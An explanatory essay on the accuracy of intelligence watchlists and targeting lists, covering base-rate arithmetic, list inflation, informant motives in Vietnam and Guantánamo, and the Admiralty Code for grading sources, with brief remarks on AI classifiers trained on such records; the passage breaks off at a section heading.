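# Source reliability and list inflation in intelligence watchlists and targeting lists, and what they imply for AI classification

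## What intelligence lists are and how their accuracy can be judged

Intelligence agencies, armies and police forces keep lists of people they intend to watch, arrest or kill. Most of the names come from other people, such as informers or prisoners under interrogation, and an officer has to decide how far to believe each report and whether to enter the name. The records of these programs show that officers often have little way to tell a good source from a bad one, and that the lists tend to grow well past the number of people the agency set out to find. An AI system trained on old list records learns the mistakes in them, and the output of a system that combines reports about people is open to the same doubts as the sources of those reports.

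A list program is an organisation's routine for compiling, approving, keeping and acting on a list of named people. The kinds differ in what happens to those people. People on a watchlist get extra attention, and may be searched at the airport or refused a visa. A detention list names people for arrest, now or in a future crisis. The FBI at one point had at least 26,000 people on a list for round-up in a "national emergency", according to *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the final report of the US Senate's Church Committee. A targeting list names people for soldiers or police to hunt down and capture or kill.

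Real lists can span several of these categories. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, describes the several tiers of the US terrorist watchlist. People on the top tier, the No Fly List, cannot board any flight to, from or over the United States. People on the bottom tier do not meet the watchlist's ordinary standard of suspicion but have some connection to a person who does, and they may lose access to faster airport screening. The Phoenix program in South Vietnam (1968 to 1972) used one word, "neutralization", for a suspect killed, captured or induced to defect. *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (Douglass, 2015) counts 22,215 captures and 15,438 killings in the program's surviving database. How much error is tolerable in a list depends on these consequences, because a mistake that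 causes a nuisance at an airport gate can get someone killed when an armed patrol acts on the list.

### From report to removal

A name usually passes through eight steps:

1. Report: a source tells an officer something about a person.
2. Grading: the officer judges source reliability (how far the source deserves trust, mainly on past reports) and, separately, information credibility (how likely this particular report is to be true, given everything else the officer knows).
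3. Nomination: an officer or agency proposes the person for the list.
4. Approval: another office compares the proposal with the list's criteria and accepts or rejects it.
5. Merging: clerks or software join the entry to records from other agencies, and copies go out to the list's users.
6. Action: somebody searches, arrests, turns away or shoots the person.
7. Review: somebody looks again at whether the entry should stand.
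8. Removal: somebody deletes the entry and, with luck, all the copies.

The FBI's formal procedure in 2009 illustrates the middle steps. A field office that opened an international terrorism investigation had ten working days to notify a headquarters unit, which checked the nomination form for completeness and accuracy. The National Counterterrorism Center then reviewed the form and entered the name in its own database. The Terrorist Screening Center (since renamed the Threat Screening Center) made a last quality check, put the name on the watchlist, and sent the updated list every night to border, visa and police databases and to some allied governments. Because all three later offices worked from what the field office had sent them, they could catch a missing birth date or a form that did not meet the rules, but would have had difficulty detecting an informer's lie.

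The steps also form a loop, because one action can supply dozens of new reports. In March 1971 a Communist official named To Van Xiem, whom no blacklist had mentioned, defected in the Mekong Delta, and within four days the Phoenix database had a record of him. Interrogators in Saigon questioned him that July and produced a 30-page report with names and details of 52 other people.

The steps do not always come in order. Douglass found that about two thirds of the entries in the Phoenix database were made after the suspect had died, been captured or defected. Those entries recorded an action and did not guide it. Any nomination or approval of those suspects must have happened elsewhere, if it happened at all.

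Review is the step that most easily goes without the information it needs. A police officer who stops a driver and gets a possible watchlist match is in a good position to notice that the record is wrong or out of date, but this helps the review only if the officer calls in the match. GAO interviewed 26 law enforcement bodies in four states, and 12 reported that their officers did not consistently call in possible matches.

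### Precision, false positives and base rates

Precision is the share of listed people who meet the list's criteria. A false positive is a listed person who does not meet them. The base rate is the share of the whole population that meets them. For clandestine organisations the base rate is usually tiny, which is the main reason lists of their members have low precision.

Take a population of 1,000,000, of whom 1,000 belong to a secret organisation. The police have a test (it might be a rule about what an informer must report before a name goes on the list) which picks out 90% of members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It picks out 900 of the 1,000 members. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000 people, which is 9,990. The list therefore holds 10,890 names, and its precision is

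900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 0.083, or about 8%.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of members the test picks out and *f* the share of non-members it wrongly flags, then

precision = *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

As *b* approaches zero, so does the first term in the denominator, but the second does not. The Cato Institute made this point in arguing against behavioural screening of airline passengers.

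The 1% is the share of non-members who are wrongly flagged. About 92% of the people on the list are non-members, and the usual mistake is to conclude that only 1% of them are. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* calls this the base rate fallacy and gives a medical example. If 1,000 people are tested for a disease that one of them has, a test with a 1% false alarm rate should produce 11 positive results, ten of them wrong.

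Changing one thing at a time in the example shows what precision responds to.

| Case | Members in the population | Members listed | Others listed | Total entries | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 of 1,000,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8.3% |
| Test picks out every member | 1,000 of 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 10,990 | 9.1% |
| Test wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 1,000 of 1,000,000 | 900 | 999 | 1,899 | 47.4% |
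| Same test, narrower population | 1,000 of 10,000 | 900 | 90 | 990 | 90.9% |
| Twice as many members | 2,000 of 1,000,000 | 1,800 | 9,980 | 11,780 | 15.3% |
| Looser test (picks out 95%, wrongly flags 3%) | 1,000 of 1,000,000 | 950 | 29,970 | 30,920 | 3.1% |

Detecting a larger share of members barely improves a list's accuracy. Cutting false alarms tenfold improves it a great deal, but most people on the list are still innocent. Starting from a population where members are common helps most. A mediocre test can serve an agency well if it already has sound reasons to look at one village or network, but the test fails badly when applied to the whole country.

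Precision doesn't count the 100 members the test missed. An agency could reach 100% by listing only one person it was sure of, so precision needs to be reported with the share of members found.

Accuracy is harder to judge when the criterion for listing is less clear than "is a member", as it usually is. The main standard for the US watchlist covers anyone "known or reasonably suspected" of involvement in terrorism. A harmless person with a suspicious-looking file meets that standard, so an agency can be right that nearly everyone on its list belongs there while a critic is also right that nearly everyone on it is harmless. Vaguer criteria make accuracy even harder to judge. Robert Jackson, the US Attorney General, warned in 1940 that there were "no definite standards" for what counted as subversive activity, unlike murder. Nobody can measure the precision of a list of "subversives" without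 first setting such a standard.

### List inflation and other reasons for growth

List inflation occurs when the number of entries on a list grows faster than the number of people who meet its stated criteria. A list may also grow because the threat has grown, and an agency will naturally offer that explanation when asked about the increase.

The last two rows of the table show two ways a list can grow. When the number of members doubles and the test stays the same, the list gets only 8% longer, because most of the people on it are not members. When the number of members stays the same and the police loosen the test a little, the list nearly triples, adding about 20,000 names, of whom 50 are members. So if a list suddenly doubles or triples, a looser test is a better first guess than a rise in membership. This assumes that the test is applied to the whole population. Where agents follow leads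 from one known member to the next, the length of the list should track membership more closely.

Sometimes the criteria for a list change. In 2025 the US government designated a number of drug cartels and gangs as terrorist organisations, and by that December it had added about 35,000 of their members to the terrorist watchlist, according to testimony in *President Trump's Leadership Stops Terrorists* (2025), a release from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026* (Giaritelli, 2026) reported that by July 2026 border officers were on course to encounter 12,292 known or suspected terrorists that year, some 16 times as many as before. The government had already tracked cartel members as members of transnational criminal organisations, The Washington Times (2025) reported, so border officers should have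 flagged them anyway, though a new push to collect intelligence on the cartels has probably added names too. Under the definition above, this is not list inflation, since the number of people who meet the criteria rose along with the number of entries. Nor is it evidence of more terrorism, because figures from before and after the change count different things.

A watchlist can contain more records than people, because each alias can have its own record. The US watchlist held more than 1.1 million "identities" at the end of 2008, but its managers put the number of people at around 400,000. Counting records instead of people may also explain a discrepancy in the cartel figures. Fox News, citing an unnamed senior official, put the 2025 additions at 85,000, and in one place described them as new identities in the database that feeds the watchlist. At about two records per person, 35,000 people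 would produce something near that number, though the cut-off dates may differ as well. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the government does not publish the size of the list. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* relies on media reports for its figure of about 2 million people at the end of 2023.

### How anyone learns that a listing was wrong

In practice, nobody knows who the real members are, unlike in the worked example, where all 1,000 are known. Evidence about wrongful listing comes from four sources, each of which misses something different.

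Sample audits are the most systematic. For the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), auditors drew 216 terrorism investigations from the Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis field offices and compared the physical case files with the watchlist paperwork. Because they started from the investigations, they could find people missing from the list as well as people wrongly kept on it. In 15% of the cases, the FBI had failed to nominate somebody whom its own policy required it to nominate. The auditors also reviewed all 68,669 identities that the watchlist attributed to the FBI and found that 35% had no link to a current terrorism case. These figures are valuable, but they measure whether entries agreed with the files and the rules. An entry would have passed even if an informer had invented the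 story in the file. Three offices are also a weak basis for conclusions about the whole Bureau.

Court cases can examine a listing more closely, since a judge can in principle make the agency defend the accusation itself. But a person has to suspect a listing before suing over it, and the Church Committee stressed that the targets of secret programs often never suspect they are targets. American policy is generally neither to confirm nor to deny that someone is on the watchlist, and agencies withhold or heavily redact the reasons when people request their records. GAO reports that if someone who sues has also filed a complaint through the official channel, the Threat Screening Center gives the relevant agencies ten days to update their information, and the person may come off the list as a result. Some of the weakest entries therefore probably disappear before any judge rules on them.

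Later reviews by the agencies themselves, often after a complaint, also provide evidence of a list's accuracy. Between December 2021 and September 2023, US citizens and residents sent roughly 20,000 inquiries to the government's redress program for travellers, of which 289 concerned the terrorist watchlist. In 21 of those, the traveller was not on the list and had been confused with someone who was. Of the remaining 268 people, the government removed 88, moved 9 to a lower tier and left 171 where they were. Just Security, a law and policy site critical of the watchlist, highlighted that roughly a third were removed.

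The one-third share can't be applied to the whole watchlist, because it covers only people who noticed trouble and complained, and US citizens and residents make up less than 1% of the larger database of international terrorist identities that feeds the list. Removal also doesn't prove that the original entry was wrong. The accusation may have proved false, or an innocent traveller's details may have got into someone else's record, but a correctly listed person may also have since cut ties with a suspect. Nor do the 171 unchanged cases show that those entries were correct, since the reviewers belong to the same agencies that made them.

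Opened archives offer the fullest view, but usually decades late. Douglass notes that the files of the Stasi, the East German secret police, and of the Guatemalan National Police are comprehensive but so unstructured that analysing them will take a major effort. The Phoenix database is far tidier, with 73,712 suspects and 45 attributes for each, but it still misled good researchers. In 2007 the political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used it to test whether strong evidence against a suspect made neutralization more likely. They relied on a field marked "confirmed", which meant that three different sources, or one irrefutable one, had identified the person. Confirmed suspects appeared to be much less likely than other suspects to be killed or captured.

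The result came from a file conversion. The original IBM mainframe stored the field as a single bit, 0 or 1. When archivists or technicians moved the data to a modern format, every 0 became "No", including the zeros in 48,074 neutralization records for which the field had never applied. Those suspects now looked like unconfirmed people whom the program had neutralized anyway. This database therefore cannot support the comparison that Kalyvas and Kocher wanted to make. Anyone who trains a classifier on such records risks the same error, because "No" in an old file may mean only that nobody collected the information.

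### Which programs outsiders know about

Most of what outsiders know about list programs comes from those that were exposed. After the Soviet Union fell, historians gained access to the records of the mass operations of 1937 and 1938, in which Moscow set the number of people each region was to shoot or send to camps. Much of what is public about the detention lists that the FBI kept in the United States from 1939 into the 1970s came out through the Senate inquiry. Lawsuits and leaked files revealed much of what is known about Guantánamo, the American prison in Cuba that has held terrorism suspects since 2002. In Colombia, bereaved families and later prosecutors established that soldiers had killed civilians, mostly between 2002 and 2008, and reported them as guerrillas who died in combat.

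State and city auditors have examined the gang databases that American police departments have kept since the 1980s. Federal auditors have repeatedly examined the consolidated US terrorist watchlist, which dates from 2004. Edward Snowden's leak revealed SKYNET, an American program from around 2012 that scored mobile phone users in Pakistan on how likely they were to have terrorist links. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists about Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza from 2023 to mark people as suspected militants.

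The publicly known cases are far from a random sample, because a careful program that stayed secret leaves no public record, and neither does a bad one run by a government that never fell. They are good evidence of how errors get into a list, but not of how often lists in general are wrong. People can also keep disagreeing about a program after it becomes public. More than thirty-five years after Phoenix ended, its admirers still called it devastatingly effective and its critics called it an assassination campaign. RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* (2009) placed the truth somewhere between these views.

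Accuracy was also a low priority in some of these programs. The Soviet operations were instruments of terror, and a regional police chief who listed harmless people was often doing what Moscow wanted. American domestic intelligence was much milder, but the Church Committee found that agencies had often watched citizens for political beliefs that posed no threat of violence. The FBI investigated the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, for more than twenty-five years to see whether it had connections with the Communist Party. A report from the first year had already noted the NAACP's "strong tendency" to avoid Communist activities, and nothing the Bureau collected afterwards rebutted this.

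## Why people supply names: rewards, grudges and interrogation

People give names to the authorities for money, to settle private quarrels, out of fear or duty, or because an interrogator is pressing them. Different motives lead to different mistakes, but an officer reading the finished report often can't tell why a source gave a name. Somebody after a reward may pass off a farmer as a guerrilla, while a prisoner who wants better treatment may agree that he recognises every photograph he sees.

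### Rewards

South Vietnam's Chieu Hoi ("Open Arms") amnesty program invited members of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, to change sides. From 1967 to 1969, under a scheme called Third Party Inducement, the government also paid a reward to anyone who persuaded a Communist to defect. The historian Mark Moyar described the results in a book on the Phoenix program, quoted in Strick van Linschoten's *Vietnam's Kill-Capture Raids* (2011). Some people persuaded friends or relatives to leave the Viet Cong, but others brought in friends or relatives who had never belonged to it and split the reward with them. Officials took a cut for tolerating this, and some encouraged it because it kept American money coming. In some places, the Americans thought that as many as half of the people who came in through the scheme were not Viet Cong.

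Real guerrillas cheated too. A man could defect, collect the reward, go home, and defect again in another province under another name, because officials in different provinces rarely shared information. An American general, James Herbert, told Moyar that a guerrilla could "almost make a living giving himself up across the country". So the scheme's records included people who had never been members and counted some members several times.

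*The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971* (Koch 1973), a history written for RAND, helps to explain why the authorities caught so little of this. The reception centres were supposed to check that each arrival was a genuine defector, but they never had enough trained staff, and low salaries led to corruption. Until late 1971, the police had no automated way to track defectors after release. Defectors also left the centres with a six-month deferment from military service, which alone would have given young men with no connection to the guerrillas some reason to pose as defectors.

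It is hard to say how far this inflated the national figures. Defections peaked in 1969, at 47,023, and Koch mentions continuing efforts that year to remove the inflation from the statistics. But the government was also taking over territory that the Viet Cong had held, which put many more potential defectors within reach. The estimate of "as many as half" covers only some places and only people who came through this one scheme, so it does not apply to all the defectors of those years. Moyar had no obvious wish to exaggerate the fraud, since he believed that the units hunting Communists had killed or captured more of them than the CIA's own papers showed.

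After the attacks of September 2001, the United States offered bounties in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Unlike the fake defectors of South Vietnam, who had agreed to the lie and got a share of the money, the people sold for these bounties had no say. One leaflet promised "wealth and power beyond your dreams" and millions of dollars for help in catching al-Qaeda and Taliban "murderers". Another, printed to look like a banknote, came with an offer of about $4,285 for help in capturing a fighter. Dawn's *CIA paid millions for Al Qaeda hunt* quotes the memoir of Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, who wrote that his country had captured 689 people, handed 369 of them to the United States and earned "bounties totalling millions of dollars". In The Guantánamo Testimonials Project's *Bessam Muhammed Saleh al Dubaikey*, a prisoner says that a Pakistani captor told him there was nothing against him,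 then asked him for $5,000, which the captor said was the price the Americans would pay for each man. The prisoner had good reason to say this even if it was untrue, but his account is consistent with the sums on offer.

The number of men who arrived at Guantánamo this way is disputed. In 2004 and 2005 military panels reviewed whether each prisoner was an "enemy combatant", meaning roughly anyone who had been part of the Taliban, al-Qaeda or allied forces, or had supported them. Before each hearing the military wrote a short unclassified summary of the evidence. Denbeaux, Denbeaux and colleagues coded 517 of these summaries at the Seton Hall law school for *Report on Guantanamo Detainees* (2006). The two Denbeauxs also represented two of the prisoners. The report found that Pakistan or the Northern Alliance, the Afghan militias fighting the Taliban, had arrested 86% of the detainees. The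 Pentagon then asked West Point's Combating Terrorism Center to address the Seton Hall criticisms. The resulting study, Felter and Brachman's *An Assessment of 516 Combatant Status Review Tribunal (CSRT) Unclassified Summaries* (2007), used the same documents, less one duplicate.

| Captor given in the summary | Denbeaux and colleagues | Felter and Brachman |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 36% | 21% |
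| Northern Alliance or other Afghan forces | 11% | 10% |
| United States | 5% | 5% |
| Coalition, other or unclear | 4% | 8% |
| Not stated | 44% | 55% |

The well-known 86% is a share of only those summaries that gave some information about the capture, and 44% of all summaries gave none. Of all 517 prisoners, the proven share is 47%. The two teams differ over Pakistan mainly because the Seton Hall row also includes men captured in Pakistan whose captor the summary did not name. In the West Point count, 188 summaries clearly name a captor, and 158 of them (84%) name Pakistan or the Northern Alliance. Both teams found that American troops had seized few of the men whose captors are known, so whoever judged those prisoners had to start from someone else's account. Neither team could tell which captors had been paid.

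Bounty hunters handed over a prisoner and a story about him at the same time, and Denbeaux and colleagues pointed out that soldiers in the field had little opportunity to check the story before the bounty hunter left. The clearest failures were the cases of the Uighurs, about two dozen Chinese Muslims who had fled persecution at home. Bounty hunters turned them over in Pakistan, and the military classed them as enemy combatants. The government later conceded that many of them were not enemy combatants.

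### Grudges

People with a grudge will supply names without being paid. *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), by Stathis Kalyvas, centres on this kind of denunciation. An army fighting guerrillas needs to know which villagers are working for the other side, and usually only their neighbours can tell it. But the neighbours have their own quarrels over land, debts or a broken engagement, and an accusation is an easy way to get rid of a rival. Much of the killing that looks political to outsiders therefore has private motives. Kalyvas expected people to denounce each other most where one side was strong enough to protect them from revenge, and to keep quiet where control was evenly contested.

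Historians have found similar motives in the archives of dictatorships. Robert Gellately's work on Gestapo files and Sheila Fitzpatrick's on Soviet letters of denunciation both describe ordinary people turning in spouses, colleagues and neighbours, sometimes to get a neighbour's room. Any count of private motives in such files is uncertain, because people who write to the police rarely admit to spite and historians have to infer it from a lawsuit or divorce that happens to appear in the same folder.

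A spiteful report can be true. A woman who tells the police that her husband listens to foreign radio may hate him and still be right. Kalyvas's theory depends on informers being right fairly often, because an army that kills the wrong people gives villagers no reason to think that obeying it will keep them safe. A grudge does reliably distort the choice of whom to report. Of two men who both help the guerrillas, the one with enemies in the village goes on the list. The list will therefore make members of the underground seem more quarrelsome, or more likely to own land that somebody else wants, than they really are.

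Governments also bear grudges, and their accusations can enter another country's files. Huzaifa Parhat, one of the Uighurs, argued in court that several key statements against him had come from the Chinese government, which he and the others had fled. In *Parhat v. Gates* (2008), a federal appeals court held that evidence for a detention had to be in a form that let both the military panel and the court assess its reliability, and that the evidence against Parhat did not meet that standard. The court did not need to decide whether the statements had come from the Chinese government. American officials had other reasons to be careful with Chinese information. The Miami Herald's *WikiLeaks reveal prison secrets* reports that in the prison's first years the Pentagon let Chinese and Russian interrogators question prisoners there, and that information from those sessions ended up in some of the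 prisoners' assessments.

### Fear and duty

Fear leads some people to give names and others to stay silent. Feroz Abassi, a Briton who spent more than three years at Guantánamo, said that some of the informers there were "trying to save themselves" and thought that it would help "to point fingers". People in that position tend to name the people around them, which in a prison means other prisoners. In Vietnam, people also had reason to fear the insurgents. The Viet Cong made defection punishable by death, so many people who could have named real members presumably never did. A list built where both fears operate may be too long and still have large gaps, which will be worst where the insurgents are strongest.

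People who report from a sense of duty have the least reason to make anything up, and their usual mistake is to misread what they have seen. For example, a stranger with a rifle may alarm someone who doesn't know that half the district carries one. Trained analysts made a similar mistake at Guantánamo. Denbeaux and colleagues found that 39% of the summaries cited a Kalashnikov rifle and 27% cited a stay in a guest house or safe house, though rifles are common in Afghanistan and travellers ordinarily stay in guest houses. In a handful of cases the evidence included a Casio watch. Felter and Brachman accepted the point about rifles and put prisoners who had only handled small arms in a lower threat category, but they rejected the point about guest houses because al-Qaeda had used some of them to move recruits.

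### Interrogation

An interrogator controls how a prisoner sleeps, what he eats and perhaps when he goes home, so the prisoner has a strong reason to work out what the interrogator wants to hear.

In 2011 WikiLeaks released more than 750 secret assessments of Guantánamo prisoners. Reporters from the McClatchy newspaper group found that information from just eight prisoners appeared in the files of some 255 men, about a third of everyone the prison had held (Press Herald, *Report questions truth of detainees' stories*, 2011). An earlier McClatchy story put the number at 235 or more. The cases of four of the eight show how such testimony becomes unreliable.

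Mohammed Basardah, a Yemeni who described himself as a former jihadist, appeared in at least 131 files. He accused fellow prisoners of having trained at camps or fought against the Americans. An interrogator had advised against using him as early as May 2002, citing emotional problems and limited knowledge. An assessment in 2008 still called his first-hand knowledge questionable, and noted that a surprising number of prisoners seemed willing to incriminate themselves to him. In a document that year, the prison's commander called a Yemeni informant, evidently the same man, "invaluable", but warned that his information needed checking against other sources. Prison officials had used one of his identifications as a model in a guide for analysts.

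Abdul Rahim al Janko, a Syrian cited in 20 files, changed his story so often trying to please his interrogators that, according to his file, it was "difficult to determine what is factual". Muhammad al Qahtani, a Saudi, appeared in at least 31 files. His interrogators reportedly questioned him for 20 hours at a stretch and led him around on a leash. He began retracting his statements in the winter of 2002 to 2003, but analysts decided, based on other information, that his first account was true. Ibn al Shaykh al Libi, a Libyan cited in at least 38 files, told the CIA in 2004 that he had exaggerated his rank in al-Qaeda because he thought the Americans wanted that. He also said he had made up links between Iraq and al-Qaeda to avoid being mistreated or tortured by Egyptian interrogators.

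These totals count every appearance in a file, and not every appearance was an accusation. Sometimes the informer had only explained how one militant group was related to another. In some files, the analyst had pasted in Basardah's statement about the guilt of everyone caught at Tora Bora, the mountain region where Osama bin Laden's circle had taken refuge. Reusing a general claim this way is arguably worse for a list program than lying, because it turned one sentence about a group into evidence against each man in it, whether or not the informer had ever met him.

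Analysts who doubted one of the eight usually recorded their doubts in that man's own file. His statements appeared in the files of the men he had accused, but the doubts seldom did. In 2009 a federal judge ordered the release of Saeed Hatim, another prisoner, and pointed out that Basardah had accused Hatim years after interrogators knew there was a problem with Basardah. The government was still describing Basardah's information as "accurate, reliable".

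Sometimes the interrogators supplied the names. Intelligence officers showed photographs of Guantánamo prisoners to captives in the CIA's secret prisons abroad. One of these captives, Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA waterboarded scores of times, recognized some of the faces. An interrogator who shows a photograph has already chosen the suspect, and the captive only has to say yes. This makes a false identification much easier to give than a false name, because the captive doesn't have to think of a real person to accuse.

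### How one source seeds many entries

Interrogation also yields many names at once. To Van Xiem, the Communist defector whose interrogation produced 52 names, was a plausible source for that many. He had been a party member for some twenty years, had come south in 1966 in a group of 57, and had held provincial posts since. But the Phoenix record of who he was rested on his own confession, and Douglass, who pieced his story together, does not say how many of the 52 went onto a list. South Vietnam also employed defectors as interrogators, and Phoenix did so increasingly from 1968, according to Koch. A defector's view of who mattered in the movement could therefore shape other people's reports as well as his own.

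Suppose that each of the 52 names has a four in five chance of being right. If they came from 52 unconnected informers, the agency should expect about ten mistakes and would be unlucky to get more than sixteen. Suppose instead that they all came from one man, who has a four in five chance of being truthful and otherwise made everything up. The expected number of mistakes is still about ten, but the actual number will be either none or 52. If the agency checks five names and all five are wrong, it has good reason to throw out the other 47, provided that each entry records its source.

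Errors also multiply when the agency arrests the people named and interrogates them for more names. In the invented case below, a member names ten people, eight of whom are members. Each of the ten then names ten more. The members are again right eight times out of ten, but the two innocent people know nobody in the organisation and can only guess, so all their names are wrong.

| Round of interrogation | New names | Members among them | Precision |
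|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Second | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| Third | 1,000 | 512 | 51% |
| All rounds | 1,110 | 584 | 53% |

Precision falls entirely because interrogators question people who have nothing to tell but feel obliged to say something; the members themselves are as truthful as before. If members are right with probability *p*, precision in round *n* is *p* to the power *n*. Real networks overlap, so the number of people named would grow more slowly, and an innocent man might name a member by luck. Confirming each person's membership independently before asking him for names keeps precision at 80% in every round. That takes time, and an agency in a hurry, or one with a monthly goal for captures as Phoenix had, will be tempted to skip it.

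### What reviewers made of the Guantánamo files

Guantánamo is unusual because several groups reviewed the same cases. Military panels in 2004 and 2005 reviewed 558 prisoners and confirmed 520 as enemy combatants. Teams at Seton Hall and West Point then drew opposite conclusions from the case summaries. At Seton Hall, Denbeaux and colleagues reported that 55% of the prisoners had committed no hostile act against the United States or its allies and that only 8% were described as al-Qaeda fighters, though in their own breakdown the 8% covers fighters for any group. At West Point, Felter and Brachman put 73% in their highest category, "demonstrated threat".

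Most of the difference between the two studies comes from definitions. The Seton Hall team counted a hostile act only if the summary had a separate paragraph alleging one. The West Point team searched the whole summary and found statements about waging or supporting hostilities in 56% of cases. It then added men who had attended a training camp, served as fighters or handled weapons heavier than a rifle, which raised the figure to 73%. Only 56 of the 516 men had admitted to fighting American or coalition forces.

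According to JURIST's *CSRT summaries show most Guantanamo detainees pose terror threat* (2007), the West Point report accused the Seton Hall report of speculative conclusions. The charge is fair for at least one figure. Some summaries linked a prisoner to "al Qaeda or Taliban" without specifying which, and Denbeaux and colleagues reasoned that if the government couldn't decide after four years, the man probably belonged to neither. Without that inference, the share of prisoners with no stated tie to either group falls from 18% to 11%.

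A larger weakness of both studies is that they measured what the military had alleged. Felter and Brachman wrote that they could not comment on whether the summaries were true, and the Seton Hall team took them as given. If Basardah had invented a man's time in a training camp, one study would count him as a "demonstrated threat" and the other as a prisoner with no hostile act, and neither team would have known the story was invented.

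In 2009 President Obama ordered a new review of everyone still in the prison, and more than 60 officials from across the government collected the underlying evidence and re-examined the sources. The Guantanamo Review Task Force's *Final Report* (2010) lists the outcomes for 240 men: 126 approved for transfer to other countries, 36 with active referrals for prosecution, 48 to remain in detention without trial, and 30 Yemenis to stay until conditions in Yemen improved or another country would take them. The reviewers found that some earlier assessments made claims the cited document did not support. Others stated as fact what came from uncorroborated statements or raw reports of doubtful reliability. In a few cases the evidence was worse for the prisoner than the old file had suggested.

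The Task Force stressed that approving a transfer did not mean that the man was harmless or that the government had lacked the right to hold him, so the 126 transfers should not be counted as 126 mistakes. It judged the evidence of any involvement with terrorist groups or fighting to be scant for only "a small handful" of the 126. The reviewers thought most were low-level foreign fighters, and in many instances they largely agreed with the earlier assessments. These findings are evidence in favour of the informers and captors, who had often delivered men with some connection to the war. They give much less support to the officials who had called the prisoners "the worst of the worst", since the reviewers thought that only about 10% of the 240 had played a direct part in plots against American targets.

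The courts judged the evidence more strictly. By January 2010, judges had ordered the release of 29 of the 240 detainees. The government conceded 18 of those cases, 17 of them brought by Uighurs. In the other 11, a judge weighed the evidence and ruled the detention unlawful because the man had neither been part of nor substantially supported al-Qaeda, the Taliban or their allies.

These proportions don't describe all 779 men who passed through Guantánamo, because about 530 had left before the review began. If officials released the men with the weakest cases against them first, the share of mistakes among all 779 was higher than among the men reviewed. Some evidence suggests that not all of the men released early were innocent. The Defense Intelligence Agency came to believe or suspect that about a quarter of the 500 or so freed under President Bush had gone on to fight the United States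 or its allies. But that count includes men who were only suspected, and a man who takes up arms after years in an American prison was not necessarily a fighter when he arrived. The Task Force could not always determine what a prisoner had done before his capture. Much of the information about these men came from their own statements in custody or from those of other prisoners.

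## Grading sources: the Admiralty Code and its tests

An officer who can't tell why an informer has given a name can still record how trustworthy the informer seems, so that colleagues who never meet the informer can take that into account. Many agencies do this with the Admiralty Code, in which an officer grades the source from A to F and the report from 1 to 6. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the code around the time of the Second World War, and the usual account credits its director, John Godfrey. The code spread to NATO and the US Army, and Hanson (2015) reports in *The Admiralty Code* that many police departments use it too.

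### The two scales

The wording below comes from a 1971 US Army manual, which called the second scale "accuracy". Some later versions describe a rating of 1 as "completely credible".

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
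| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The worst grades are E, for a source with a record of bad reports, and 5, for a report that conflicts with what the agency already knows. F means the source has no record, and 6 means the agency has nothing to compare the report with.

The officer is supposed to judge the letter and the number independently. All 36 combinations are possible, since a known liar can tell the truth and a trusted source can make a mistake. But the Army defined the number as the chance that the claim is true, given everything else the agency knows, and it is unclear whether "everything else" includes the informer's own record. If the officer counts the record, the number already reflects the letter. If the officer leaves it out, the number describes how believable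 the claim would be in an anonymous note, which is useful to know but isn't the probability that the claim is true.

### One report, graded and read

In a hypothetical case, an informer tells a district officer that a shopkeeper collects taxes for the guerrillas. The officer looks up the informer's ten earlier reports and finds that colleagues checked five and found three true. That record seems "fairly reliable", so the officer gives the informer a C. Guerrillas do tax shops in the district, and the shopkeeper travels often, but nobody else has mentioned him. The officer rates the claim "possibly true", which is a 3, and sends the report to headquarters as a C3.

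An analyst there, who knows neither man, has to decide whether to nominate the shopkeeper. Suppose the program requires that a person be more likely than not to belong to the guerrillas. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains to put probabilities on the grades, and on average they gave a C3 report a 60% chance of being true. At 60%, the shopkeeper goes on the list. But when the captains saw only "possibly true", their answers ran from 40% to 80%, so a different analyst might leave him off. The analyst also can't tell from "C3" that the C rests on five checked reports, or that the informer owns the shop across the road.

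Grades are harder to use when the letter is good and the number is bad, or the reverse. Hanson would accept an A1 or a B2, reject a D4 or an E5, and treat a C3 as borderline. An E2 is a plausible claim from a source with a bad record, and Hanson suggests looking closely at why the source came forward. A B5 is a very surprising claim from a source who is normally right, and may have to wait for more information. But a user who treats every grade except A1 and E5 as uncertain will avoid mistakes only by probably never making a decision.

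Hanson works through the case of the Australian cruiser HMAS *Sydney*, which disappeared with everyone aboard in November 1941. The only witnesses were German sailors from the *Kormoran*, an armed raider disguised as a Dutch merchant ship. They said that the *Sydney* had come within about 1,000 yards, that they had opened fire with torpedoes and guns, and that each ship had fatally damaged the other. Australian interrogators threatened some of them with war crimes charges, which gave them a new reason to lie.

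Hanson thinks the sailors might have rated a D or an E as a source. Many of their claims were plausible but rated no higher than a 3 because nobody could verify them. Two central claims rated much lower. One was that the *Sydney*'s captain had ignored his navy's procedure of keeping a safe distance when approaching suspicious ships. The other was that a warship had sunk without exploding and yet left no survivors. The story seemed so doubtful that several search parties looked for the wrecks far from where the German captain had said his ship sank. In 2008 searchers found both ships close to the position he had given.

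Hanson considers the public's long disbelief reasonable given the evidence at the time, and it probably was. But the early searchers went further and treated the position the captain gave as evidence that the wrecks were somewhere else. A low grade is only a reason to give a report little weight. An officer could make the same mistake with a list by treating a known liar's claim that a man is innocent as evidence that he is guilty.

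### How officers assign the grades

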